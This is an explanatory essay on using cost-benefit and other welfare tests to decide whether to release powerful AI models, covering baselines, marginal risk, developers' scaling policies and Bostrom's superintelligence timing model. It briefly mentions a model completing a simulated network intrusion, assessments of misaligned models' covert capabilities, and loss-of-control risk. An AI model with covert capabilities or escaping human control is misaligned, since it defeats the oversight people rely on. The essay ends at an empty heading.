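# Comparative welfare tests for deploying powerful AI under uncertainty and concentrated harm

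## What a comparative welfare test asks

A decision passes a comparative welfare test if the combined expected welfare of the people it affects is higher with the decision than without it. Welfare means how well a life goes for the person living it, and includes health, length of life, income, security and much else. Governments apply tests of this kind, usually called cost-benefit analysis, to roads, vaccines and safety rules. A company that has trained a powerful AI model faces the same sort of choice when it decides whether to deploy the model, or make it available for use.

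The choice is hard because a general-purpose model can do good and harm through the same abilities. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Mozilla used it to find and repair 271 security flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that the same model was the first able to complete a simulated multi-step break-in to a computer network.

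Many policy documents respond to this by calling for balance. The first principle that Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, set out is that interventions should balance the technology's benefits and its material risks. They add that the harms could be severe and in some cases irreversible, and that experts disagree about how probable they are. A call for balance leaves the method of weighing unspecified. A comparative welfare test supplies one:

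Deploy if E[*W* with deployment] > E[*W* under the baseline]

*W* is total welfare, the sum of the welfare of everyone who counts. The baseline is the course of events used for comparison, such as one in which the developer withholds the model. E is expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A decision with an 80% chance of a gain of 10 and a 20% chance of a loss of 30 has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. This is the average over a long run of decisions with the same odds; a single decision results in either a gain of 10 or a loss of 30.

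### An invented release decision

Suppose a developer has finished a model and can release it broadly, release it only to vetted users, or withhold it. Both forms of release depend on the same safeguards against misuse, which will either hold or fail. The developer first puts the chance of failure at 10%.

The developer needs a unit to compare the options, which here is the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a measure health economists use to compare treatments. One QALY is one year of life in full health, or its equivalent. Each state of health has a weight between 0 for death and 1 for full health, which is multiplied by the years a person spends in that state. Two years at a weight of 0.5 make one QALY. A treatment that raises a patient's weight from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years also adds one QALY.

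The table gives the results in thousands of QALYs relative to withholding. All the numbers are invented.

| Option | Safeguards hold (90%) | Safeguards fail (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad release | +100 | −200 | +70 |
| Limited release | +40 | −20 | +34 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Broad release comes to 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70, and limited release to 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 20 = 34. The last row contains zeros because withholding the model is the baseline. People still fall ill and suffer fraud in that case, and the other rows record changes from it.

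Broad and limited release both pass the test against withholding, so the test alone does not show which is better. The natural extension is to choose the option with the highest expected value. Here that is broad release, which exceeds limited release by 36,000 QALYs. A developer that compared only broad release with withholding would reach the same verdict, but with other numbers it could approve a broad release that was worse than a limited one it had never examined.

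The +100 for broad release is a net figure. If the safeguards hold, 10 million people gain a total of 110,000 QALYs, an average of 0.011 each, or about four days in full health. But 500 of those people lose a total of 10,000 QALYs, an average of 20 each, and the formula includes only the difference between the two totals.

### What the formula leaves open

Someone can accept the formula and still have most of the decision in front of them. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, shows how much depends on the inputs. The paper compares four ways of handling a model that is useful for both attack and defence: controlled access through the developer; early access for selected defenders followed by public release; open weights with default safeguards; and open weights with minimal restrictions. Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download. For each policy Commey calculates

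*W* = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρ*t*) [*b*(*t*) − *H*(*t*)] d*t* − *I*

where *b*(*t*) is the flow of benefits at time *t*, *H*(*t*) is the flow of expected harm, and ρ is a discount rate, which makes later benefits and harms count for less than earlier ones. *I* is a one-time loss for damage that persists, such as the damage that follows because a developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them. Commey then varied thirteen inputs over three nested ranges, with 2,048 combinations of values in each. Every one of the four policies came out best somewhere, and how often each did so depended strongly on the ranges. The model therefore gives no general verdict for or against open release. Its use is to identify the quantities that a reviewer would have to estimate.

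The choice of baseline is one of the largest open questions. In the model of Landolt and colleagues, which compares public release, early release to defenders and an embargo, an embargo keeps both attackers and defenders at the previous generation of AI. In Commey's model, attackers with money and skill can still steal the weights, copy a hosted model's abilities or turn to a foreign release. Under the starting assumptions, they obtain an adequate substitute after about 1.05 years on average, compared with about 1.43 years for ordinary defenders. Nobody has measured these rates, but if they are roughly right, restriction holds back defenders for longer than the attackers it targets. A comparison with a world in which neither side advances would miss that difference.

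A comparative welfare test also has to specify whose welfare counts. Commey distinguishes a social planner, who counts all benefits and harms, from a private laboratory, which maximises its profit minus whatever share of the harm falls back on it. If that share is zero, the laboratory can count a release as a success no matter how much it harms outsiders. In Landolt and colleagues' game, the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains from each successful attack, and the laboratory's payoff counts the defender's welfare minus the loss from delaying release. If they had given the attacker's gains equal weight, the gains and losses from each attack would have summed to zero. Few people would object to leaving out a thief's profits, but that is a moral choice that someone has to make before adding up welfare, as is whether to count people in other countries and people not yet born.

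There is also some doubt about what counts as welfare. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a guide to managing the risks of downloadable models, begins with four groups of benefits from openness: outside scrutiny of models, research, wider adoption and innovation, and a broader sharing of benefits and power. An analyst could try to trace how research or adoption leads to longer and healthier lives. This is harder to do for a wider spread of power over AI, because people may value it even if it makes nobody healthier. A total in QALYs leaves it out unless someone decides how many years of health it is worth.

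The formula also uses expected value as its decision rule, which treats a 10% chance of losing 200,000 QALYs as just as bad as a certain loss of 20,000. People who give very bad outcomes more than proportional weight reject that equivalence, as do those who favour precautionary rules, which require protection against serious harm before science has established it. Expected value also requires probabilities, and the 10% in this example was chosen without evidence.

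Last, the sum does not reflect how gains and losses are distributed. If the 10 million people each gained 0.01 QALYs and nobody lost anything, the total would again be +100,000, so the test would rate that release as equal to the one in which 500 people lose 20 QALYs each.

### Pareto tests, risk limits and prohibitions

Other tests treat those two releases differently. A Pareto test, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, approves a change only if at least one person gains and nobody loses. Broad release fails it even when the safeguards hold, because 500 people end up worse off. A Pareto test never weighs one person's loss against another's gain, so it doesn't require measuring them in a common unit or adding them up. But a single loser is enough to block a change, and almost any decision that affects millions of people leaves someone worse off. A comparative welfare test lets some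 people's gains outweigh other people's losses, which makes it useful but also prompts most of the objections to it.

Safety engineers more often work with a fixed limit on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. These upper limits do not depend on benefits, so an airliner that fell short of the aviation standard would not become acceptable by carrying twice as many passengers.

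In the invented case, a regulator that capped the chance of safeguard failure at 1% would refuse both forms of release, even if the benefits were a hundred times larger. It would not object to a perfectly safe but useless model. Under a comparative welfare test, large enough benefits can justify a high risk, and a useless model would not be approved because it brings no gain.

In practice, safety regimes mix the two approaches. Many require operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so cost counts when a risk is neither intolerable nor negligible. Ziosi and colleagues also describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a new risk may be acceptable if someone has achieved an equal or greater reduction in risk elsewhere. This principle allows a risk to be offset by reductions in other risks, but not by other kinds of benefit.

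AI developers have mostly set limits using what Ziosi and colleagues call capability thresholds. These are levels of ability, for instance at helping with cyberattacks, that trigger further safeguards or stop a release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses them. Ziosi and colleagues object that ability is only a proxy for risk, since the harm also depends on who is likely to attack and how well others can defend themselves. But they don't propose replacing thresholds with cost-benefit analysis, which they consider poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty, to public goods, and to harms that can't be quantified. If they are right, the expected values in the table are the kind of figure a real developer would be least able to defend, and a limit may be easier to apply even though it ignores information about benefits.

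A third alternative is a rule that forbids certain acts, whatever the totals. Suppose the developer could win permission for broad release only by hiding failed safety tests from a regulator. If the deception changed nothing else, the expected value would still be +70,000 QALYs. Someone who thinks such deception is wrong will say that the developer may not do it and that the figure is irrelevant.

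Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. A comparative welfare test is a consequentialist test that judges consequences by a plain sum of welfare. Other moral theories hold that consequences matter, but that an act can be wrong even when it would produce the best outcome, for example because it breaks a promise or violates a right. A consequentialist can still support a firm ban on deceiving regulators if they think that developers who allow themselves exceptions will misjudge them and do more harm over time. Because this support depends on the ban's results, enough evidence of bad results would count against it.

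### Altman's remarks of October 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made an argument of this type while explaining how OpenAI differs from its rival Anthropic. He was speaking to Politico's newsletter Decoded, in an interview that PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Says AI’s Benefits Are Worth ‘Bad Things Happening’* (2026) dates to 4 October. According to Reuters' *AI benefits warrant accepting some risks, says OpenAI's Sam Altman*, he wants the world to "accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI can do for people, and so that people keep their agency. He would turn down a guarantee of no major hacks, no misuse and no scams, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI.

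Altman contrasted this with the view that AI will become so powerful and dangerous that a single laboratory in San Francisco should have it, make sure nothing bad happens and work out how to share the benefits. He said he understood the people who think so, but called the idea "a completely unacceptable trade-off". He does not name Anthropic in the words Reuters quotes. Free Press Journal's *'Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits'* connects the view with a charge against Anthropic by technology advisers close to President Trump, who say safety rules would entrench the large companies. Anthropic replied that its proposals apply only to the most advanced models, as Ekonomist's *OpenAI CEO’su Sam Altman* reports in Turkish. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the proposals aim to slow the leading companies and give smaller rivals an advantage.

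Both companies in the exchange, then, weigh the benefits of AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the risks, Amodei recalls his earlier case that AI could bring enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development. Altman had publicly endorsed Amodei's call in September to slow frontier development, and PYMNTS notes that OpenAI has recently supported stricter rules.

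Altman compares totals, and his baseline is a world in which one laboratory controls access. Broad access may well be better than that, but it does not follow that broad access now is better than broad access a few months later with stronger safeguards, or than limited release to several thousand vetted organisations. A developer with a model to release has to consider those options too. Altman's "orders of magnitude" claim is also a forecast, and his company earns money from wide use.

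Altman's appeal to agency is harder to classify. If people's freedom to use AI as they choose matters because they will mostly do good with it, its value is already included in the total of good and bad results. If that freedom matters in its own right, Altman is relying on something besides that total.

According to PYMNTS, Altman does not accept "the really catastrophic risks", among them a serious loss of control to AI. A pure comparative welfare test rules out no risk in advance, since a large enough benefit could outweigh it. Altman's position is therefore a welfare test for hacks, scams and ordinary misuse, with a separate limit for catastrophe. To apply that limit to a particular model, a developer would still have to decide how small the chance of losing control must be, because evidence is unlikely to show that it is zero.

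## Choosing what deployment is compared with

Altman's baseline was a world where one laboratory controlled AI. An assessor of a particular release can choose from at least four other baselines.

The simplest baseline for judging deployment is the world just before the decision. Another is the world as it would develop if the developer withheld the model, including any changes already under way. If the developer has competitors, that forecast may have to include a rival releasing a similar model. The last baseline is the developer's best alternative, such as releasing the model only to vetted users.

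The invented case shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose the chance that the safeguards fail is 30% instead of 10%. Relative to withholding, broad release is then worth 0.7 × 100,000 − 0.3 × 200,000 = 10,000 QALYs, and limited release is worth 0.7 × 40,000 − 0.3 × 20,000 = 22,000 QALYs. Suppose also that welfare would rise by 50,000 QALYs without any release, as existing medicines and software spread, and that a rival, if there is one, would cause three quarters of the effects of broad release, good or bad.

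| Baseline | What it assumes | Value of broad release |
|---|---|---|
| The world before the decision | Welfare stays where it was | +60 |
| Withholding, with no rival | Welfare rises by 50 anyway | +10 |
| Withholding, with a rival | Three quarters of the effects of broad release happen anyway | +2.5 |
| Best available alternative | The developer releases the model to vetted users | −12 |

The model and its safeguards are the same in every row, but broad release passes three of the comparisons and fails one. It beats withholding whenever the chance of failure is below 1/3. It beats limited release only when that chance is below 1/4, since it gains 60 more if the safeguards hold and loses 180 more if they fail. A developer that compared broad release only with withholding would therefore wrongly choose it over limited release when the chance of failure is between 1/4 and 1/3.

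The available alternatives depend on who is choosing. A developer cannot decide what its competitors do, but a government can sometimes restrain several companies at once, so it can compare deployment with options that no single company has.

### Better than before and better than otherwise

People often defend a technology by pointing out that life has improved since it arrived. This uses the world before the decision as the baseline, which can make a release look better or worse than it was. If the chance of failure were 40%, broad release would produce 20,000 fewer QALYs than withholding. With the background rise of 50,000, people would still end up 30,000 QALYs better off than before. The developer could truthfully say that things had improved since the release, even though they would have improved more without it.

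The opposite can happen when conditions are getting worse. Suppose attackers using other companies' models were going to cause the public to lose 100,000 QALYs. At a 10% chance of failure, broad release adds 70,000, which leaves people 30,000 worse off than before. A critic could blame the release for the decline, even though the release made it smaller.

A comparative welfare test estimates the difference a decision makes, so it requires a forecast of what would happen without that decision. Using the state of the world before the decision as the baseline credits or blames the decision for trends it did not cause, although that state is easier to observe.

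This difference affects a rule in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Under the policy, one sign that AI has begun to automate AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress, meaning two years' worth of improvement in one. Anthropic measures the doubling against two baselines: the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest sustained pace it has observed without such help. If progress is steady or slowing but would have been far slower without AI, it would count as a doubling against the first, counterfactual baseline but not against the second. In its July 2026 revision, Anthropic decided that this case would not cross the threshold, because a steady trend might continue and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration.

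### How marginal risk entered the debate

A model's absolute risk is the total risk it poses, with nothing subtracted for what other people do. Its marginal risk is the risk its release adds to what would exist without the release.

The term "marginal risk" became common in a debate about open model weights. Critics of open release had pointed to experiments in which a downloadable model gave out dangerous information, for example about pathogens. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that such a result means little unless researchers also check what a person could find with a search engine or a closed model. It proposed that anyone claiming a risk should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence of what open models add, assess how easily society could defend against the addition, and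 state the remaining uncertainties. It applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most did not provide enough evidence to establish the marginal risk, whether high or low.

In that debate the baseline was what already existed, so a researcher could give one group the model and another group only the internet, and compare how they did. Developers now also measure marginal risk against what competitors are likely to release. Nobody can run an experiment with models that aren't available yet, and the forecast of what competitors will release usually comes from a company that wants to release its own model.

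### Working out the effect of a rival

In the invented case, let *p* be the chance that the safeguards fail. Without a rival, broad release beats withholding if

100(1 − *p*) − 200*p* > 0, or *p* < 1/3

Now suppose that a rival will release a similar model whatever the developer does. Its safeguards are of the same kind, so both sets hold or both fail, and it would cause three quarters of the harm and three quarters of the benefit by itself. The developer's release adds only the remaining quarter, a gain of 25 or a loss of 50:

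25(1 − *p*) − 50*p* > 0, or *p* < 1/3

The cut-off stays the same because reducing gains and losses by the same proportion leaves their ratio unchanged. However, at the original 10% chance of failure, the expected gain falls from 70,000 QALYs to 17,500.

A different result follows if the developer subtracts the harm that the rival would cause anyway but still claims all of the benefit:

100(1 − *p*) − 50*p* > 0, or *p* < 2/3

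The acceptable chance of failure has doubled, although neither model has changed. At *p* = 50%, this calculation gives a gain of 25,000 QALYs, while the even-handed one gives a loss of 12,500. This one-sided discount is an error to look for in any release decision that takes competitors into account. It is easy to make because people often defend a release by saying "attackers could get this elsewhere", but the same reasoning implies that patients, programmers and researchers could too.

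Discounting benefit and harm by the same fraction isn't always right either. In Commey's model of access to dual-use AI, attackers find an adequate substitute sooner than ordinary defenders, so a rival might replace more of the harm than of the benefit. If it replaced 75% of the harm and 60% of the benefit, the cut-off would rise to 4/9, or about 44%. But a rival that vetted its users might replace 75% of the benefit and only 50% of the harm, which would lower the cut-off to 1/5, or 20%. A developer can use different fractions if it has evidence for each.

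The calculation also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. Suppose the developer's release prompts the rival to cut its testing short, adding 20,000 QALYs of expected harm. Because the even-handed discount has reduced the marginal gain to only 17,500 QALYs, even this modest reaction would turn it into a loss of 2,500.

### Anthropic's move from absolute to collective risk

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still summarised the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This is a limit on absolute risk, like the aviation standard. Even then, Anthropic had reserved the right, in a footnote, to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the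 ground that its own addition to the risk would be small.

The limit was becoming harder to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with version 3.0, a full rewrite.

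In the version in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic justifies the rewrite by arguing that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". It says that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

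For each level of capability, the policy now lists the safety measures Anthropic plans to take whatever others do and, in a second column, those it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. The two columns differ widely at the threshold for automated AI research. There Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic itself undertakes to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly. A developer could take every measure Anthropic plans for itself and still fall short of the standard that Anthropic considers safe for the world.

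Anthropic also promises a Risk Report every three to six months. The company must assess the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, then explain whether the benefits justify it. Its stated aim is that, for the world at large, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". This describes a comparative welfare test, but Anthropic does not specify a unit for the benefits or a procedure for adding them up.

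If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, and finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, it must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must set out the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight of the company, must approve the report in addition to the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

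These rules make the argument visible, and Anthropic says it will acknowledge high absolute risk even where its own share is small. But the rules still allow it to discount harms without discounting benefits. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from its systems are relatively lower in view of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It does not require itself to subtract the benefits that other systems would provide. The benefits it may count include its contributions to safety research and policy, some of which a competitor might not replace. But a reviewer should discount the ordinary benefits of a capable model, such as faster programming or better medical advice, in the same way that Anthropic discounts the harm.

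Risk assessment in practice still includes absolute risk. The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight claims about the company's own models, safeguards and threat analysis. Two of them are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Neither claim depends on whether Anthropic has competitors.

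### What developers promise to do about competitors

Anthropic's policy has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors, and two of them can require it to delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models past the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also commits to try to match a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is comparable, but this commitment doesn't require delay.

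*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated, in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus, that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The evaluation organisation METR had calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of two. METR thought it plausible that the company had met the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned against that view.

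Even so, the duties to delay may not apply. The first requires a clear lead, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led for long. The other requires strong evidence about every competitor at the frontier, so one careless or secretive competitor is enough to remove it. Neither duty applies if Anthropic is unsure whether its condition is met. Anthropic can still pause, and writes that it would strongly consider doing so in cases the appendix does not cover.

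Anthropic's clauses set out when competitors' conduct will make it more cautious, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets out when OpenAI may lower its required safeguards in response to a competitor. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model of high or critical capability without comparable protection, and judge that lowering its own safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Because the first condition concerns something a competitor has already done, it is easier to check than a forecast. But the requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer is weak if that developer has very few.

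Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 builds the comparison into its threshold. Meta committed to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios it listed and Meta could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" makes this a test of marginal risk. If a competitor's model already enabled the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own no longer did so uniquely, even though the scenario was just as dangerous. Unlike OpenAI, Meta would not have to announce an exception, because the threshold would not apply.

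The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to a limit on absolute risk. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must decide in advance how much of each systemic risk they will accept. They normally define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and they must leave a margin for error. They may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, and must otherwise hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it. A competitor's release does not change what a signatory's model can do, so it does not move the model to a lower tier. However, each developer sets its own tiers and may include estimates of risk in them, so a signatory could introduce marginal risk by estimating only the risk its model adds.

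### When every addition is small

Marginal limits also fail to cap the total risk when several developers deploy. Suppose a regulator lets each company add up to 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. If ten companies each add an independent 0.8% chance, they all comply, but together they create a chance of about 7.7%. The regulator would have rejected a single proposal that added that much risk.

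A welfare test without such a limit does not automatically allow small losses, but it can still fail when harms overlap. In a variant of the invented case, two developers have similar models, and there is a 50% chance that the safeguards fail. If they fail, the loss is 200 whether one developer releases or both do, because attackers need only one of the models. If the safeguards hold, the total benefit is 75 from one release and 100 from two.

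| What the developers do | Expected value (thousand QALYs) |
|---|---|
| Both withhold | 0 |
| One releases | −62.5 |
| Both release | −50 |

If each developer expects the other to release, each correctly calculates that its own release improves the outcome by 12,500 QALYs. Both releases then pass the test, but together they leave the world 50,000 QALYs worse off than if both developers had withheld. Neither developer has made an arithmetical mistake or discounted one side only. If each expected the other to withhold, both releases would fail the test.

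The philosopher Derek Parfit examined cases with this structure in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on mistakes in moral mathematics. In one, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can say that his shot made no difference because the victim would have died anyway. Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. In his view, an act that makes nobody worse off can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In another case, a thousand torturers each increase the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small for anyone to feel, and together they leave the victims in agony. Parfit holds that each torturer acts wrongly.

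Parfit did not reject counterfactual comparison, though. In the same chapter he imagines that four people are needed to rescue a hundred trapped miners. You could be the fourth, but someone else is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people elsewhere. If we credit each rescuer with a quarter of the hundred lives, you should go to the mine. Parfit says you should save the ten, since the miners will live either way. This is the most favourable form of the replacement argument, which holds that your participation makes no difference because somebody else will do the same thing. It works here because the outcome that will happen anyway is good and leaving frees you to do more good.

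Parfit's point means that a developer applying the welfare test should ask both what its release adds and whether that release is one of a set that together does harm. If the other developer will release regardless and cannot be influenced, a consequentialist can correctly object that the second question makes no practical difference, since withholding leaves the world at −62.5 instead of −50. But the first developer could also offer to withhold if the other does, let outsiders verify its promise, or support a rule binding both. The comparison should include these options, which are left out of a calculation that assumes the other developer will release.

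### The case against pausing alone

Developers who accept all this can still reply that somebody has to stop first, and that the company willing to do so is probably one of the more careful. If it stops, the least careful developers may take the lead. Anthropic's policy makes this argument, and its chief executive has made it in broader terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", though he also calls building it too fast reckless. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company that builds carefully can lead others to copy its safety practices, and that Anthropic could therefore reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it did not exist.

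That is another baseline, and it applies to the whole company. Anthropic's existence might make the world safer through its research and influence, even if a particular release made it more dangerous. A reviewer of that release would have to compare it with a case in which Anthropic kept its staff, research and public voice but didn't release the model.

The argument also depends on how competitors respond. Amodei acknowledges that his strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's race to build more powerful AI pushes others to race too, and that the safety standards it encourages are still badly inadequate. Both agree that competitors react to what Anthropic does. If so, Anthropic cannot credit its leadership for competitors' better safety practices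 while assuming they would have moved just as fast without it.

Other critics think Anthropic already takes too much risk. In *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a statement on the company's risk-taking with more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Their own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement.

How much of its lead a developer loses by pausing depends on how long it pauses and how far behind the next competitor is. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that models anyone can download are about four months behind closed ones on average, while the leading closed models are much closer together. A pause of a few weeks would therefore be unlikely to let downloadable models take the lead, though it might let another large company do so. In that case, the argument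 for continuing is only as strong as the evidence that the other company is less careful than the one considering a pause.

Anthropic has since held back without waiting for its competitors. In November 2026, it said it had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the training delay, and that the company had used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The delay could still hurt the company, whose prospectus, quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, warns investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. But if the company can delay for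 six weeks and keep its research and influence, the loss of both is not a fair baseline for judging a short pause, though it may be for a pause of several years.

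## Estimating the difference in welfare

After choosing a baseline, an assessor must estimate how much better or worse off people would be with the release. This requires deciding whose welfare counts, how to measure it and how probable each outcome is. In the invented case, all three were assumed. Two assessors who agree about a real model's abilities can still reach very different estimates if they count different people or use different units.

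### People alive now and people who might exist

Suppose the figures in the invented case cover only people alive at the time of the release. If the safeguards fail, some of the damage may last and harm people born later. Suppose those people lose three times as much as people alive now. The total loss from a failure is then 800,000 QALYs instead of 200,000 after broad release, and 80,000 instead of 20,000 after limited release. At the original 10% chance of failure, broad release is worth 0.9 × 100,000 − 0.1 × 800,000 = 10,000 QALYs, and limited release is worth 0.9 × 40,000 − 0.1 × 80,000 = 28,000. Counting the harm to future people changes the best option from broad to limited release. If the benefits lasted as long as the damage, broad release would again be the best option, so an assessor has to count future benefits as well as future harms.

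One form of person-affecting view counts only the interests of existing people. An impersonal view counts the welfare of everyone who will ever live, including people who will exist only if the decision goes a certain way. One argument for the narrower view is that nobody suffers a loss by never being born. But that view implies that there is nothing wrong with burying waste that will poison people in two hundred years, as long as it harms nobody alive today.

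Including future people raises a difficulty that Parfit examined in *Reasons and Persons*. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a child a month later, somebody else would have been born. Any change that affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children therefore changes who will exist. Parfit asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. A new AI system used by hundreds of millions of people could also change who is born.

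Parfit illustrates the non-identity problem with a community that chooses between conserving its resources and using them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for the next two centuries and much worse after that. By then, no one alive would have existed if the community had chosen conservation, because different people would have met and had different children. If their lives are still worth living, the choice has not made them worse off. Anyone who believes that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody must conclude that the community did not harm those later generations.

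Parfit still thought the choice was bad. He held that if the same number of people would live in either outcome, the outcome where people are worse off is worse, even if they are different people. A comparative welfare test that adds up everyone's welfare gives this result because it compares totals, regardless of whether the same people exist in both outcomes. But adding up welfare is harder to defend when the numbers differ, since a trillion people with one QALY each have more total welfare than 10 billion people with 80 QALYs each. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion, and he never found a theory that avoided it without implying something else he thought was wrong.

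### Bostrom's go/no-go model

The choice between these views matters most when a decision might kill everyone. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers such a decision from the standpoint of people alive today. Superintelligence is, roughly, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Bostrom is a philosopher whose earlier work helped draw attention to existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future.

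Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, an analogy he prefers to other writers' comparison with Russian roulette. The patient may die on the operating table but will die before long without treatment. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so the world without superintelligence isn't safe for the people in it.

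His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left to live. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

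(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Bostrom also gives a version that allows for the quality of life:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual risks of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality weights of a year of life. If life after the launch were twice as good, the cut-off would rise to 98.6%.

These results depend on the size of the assumed gain. Bostrom repeats the calculation for a launch that adds only 20 years, and the cut-off falls to 1 − 40/60, or one third. The table shows the cut-offs for two other gains, calculated with the same formula.

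| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Launching raises life expectancy if the chance that everyone dies is below |
|---|---|
| 44 years | 9% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 100 years | 60% |
| 1,400 years | 97% |

Nobody has evidence that would place the real figure in one row of this table. Doubting the longest lifespan also does little to remove its influence. Suppose someone thinks a successful launch has only a 1% chance of leading to 1,400-year lives and a 99% chance of changing nothing. Life expectancy after success is then 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40 = 53.6 years, and the cut-off is still 25%.

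The formula also treats a 1,400-year life as exactly 35 times as good as a 40-year one. Bostrom acknowledges that most people don't value their years this way. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. His later models therefore make each additional year count for less, at a rate typical of health economics studies. In the simple comparison, this rate makes the long life worth about 14 times the short one and lowers the cut-off from 97% to about 93%. The change is small because the rate is low and the gain is so large.

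### Objections to the 97% figure

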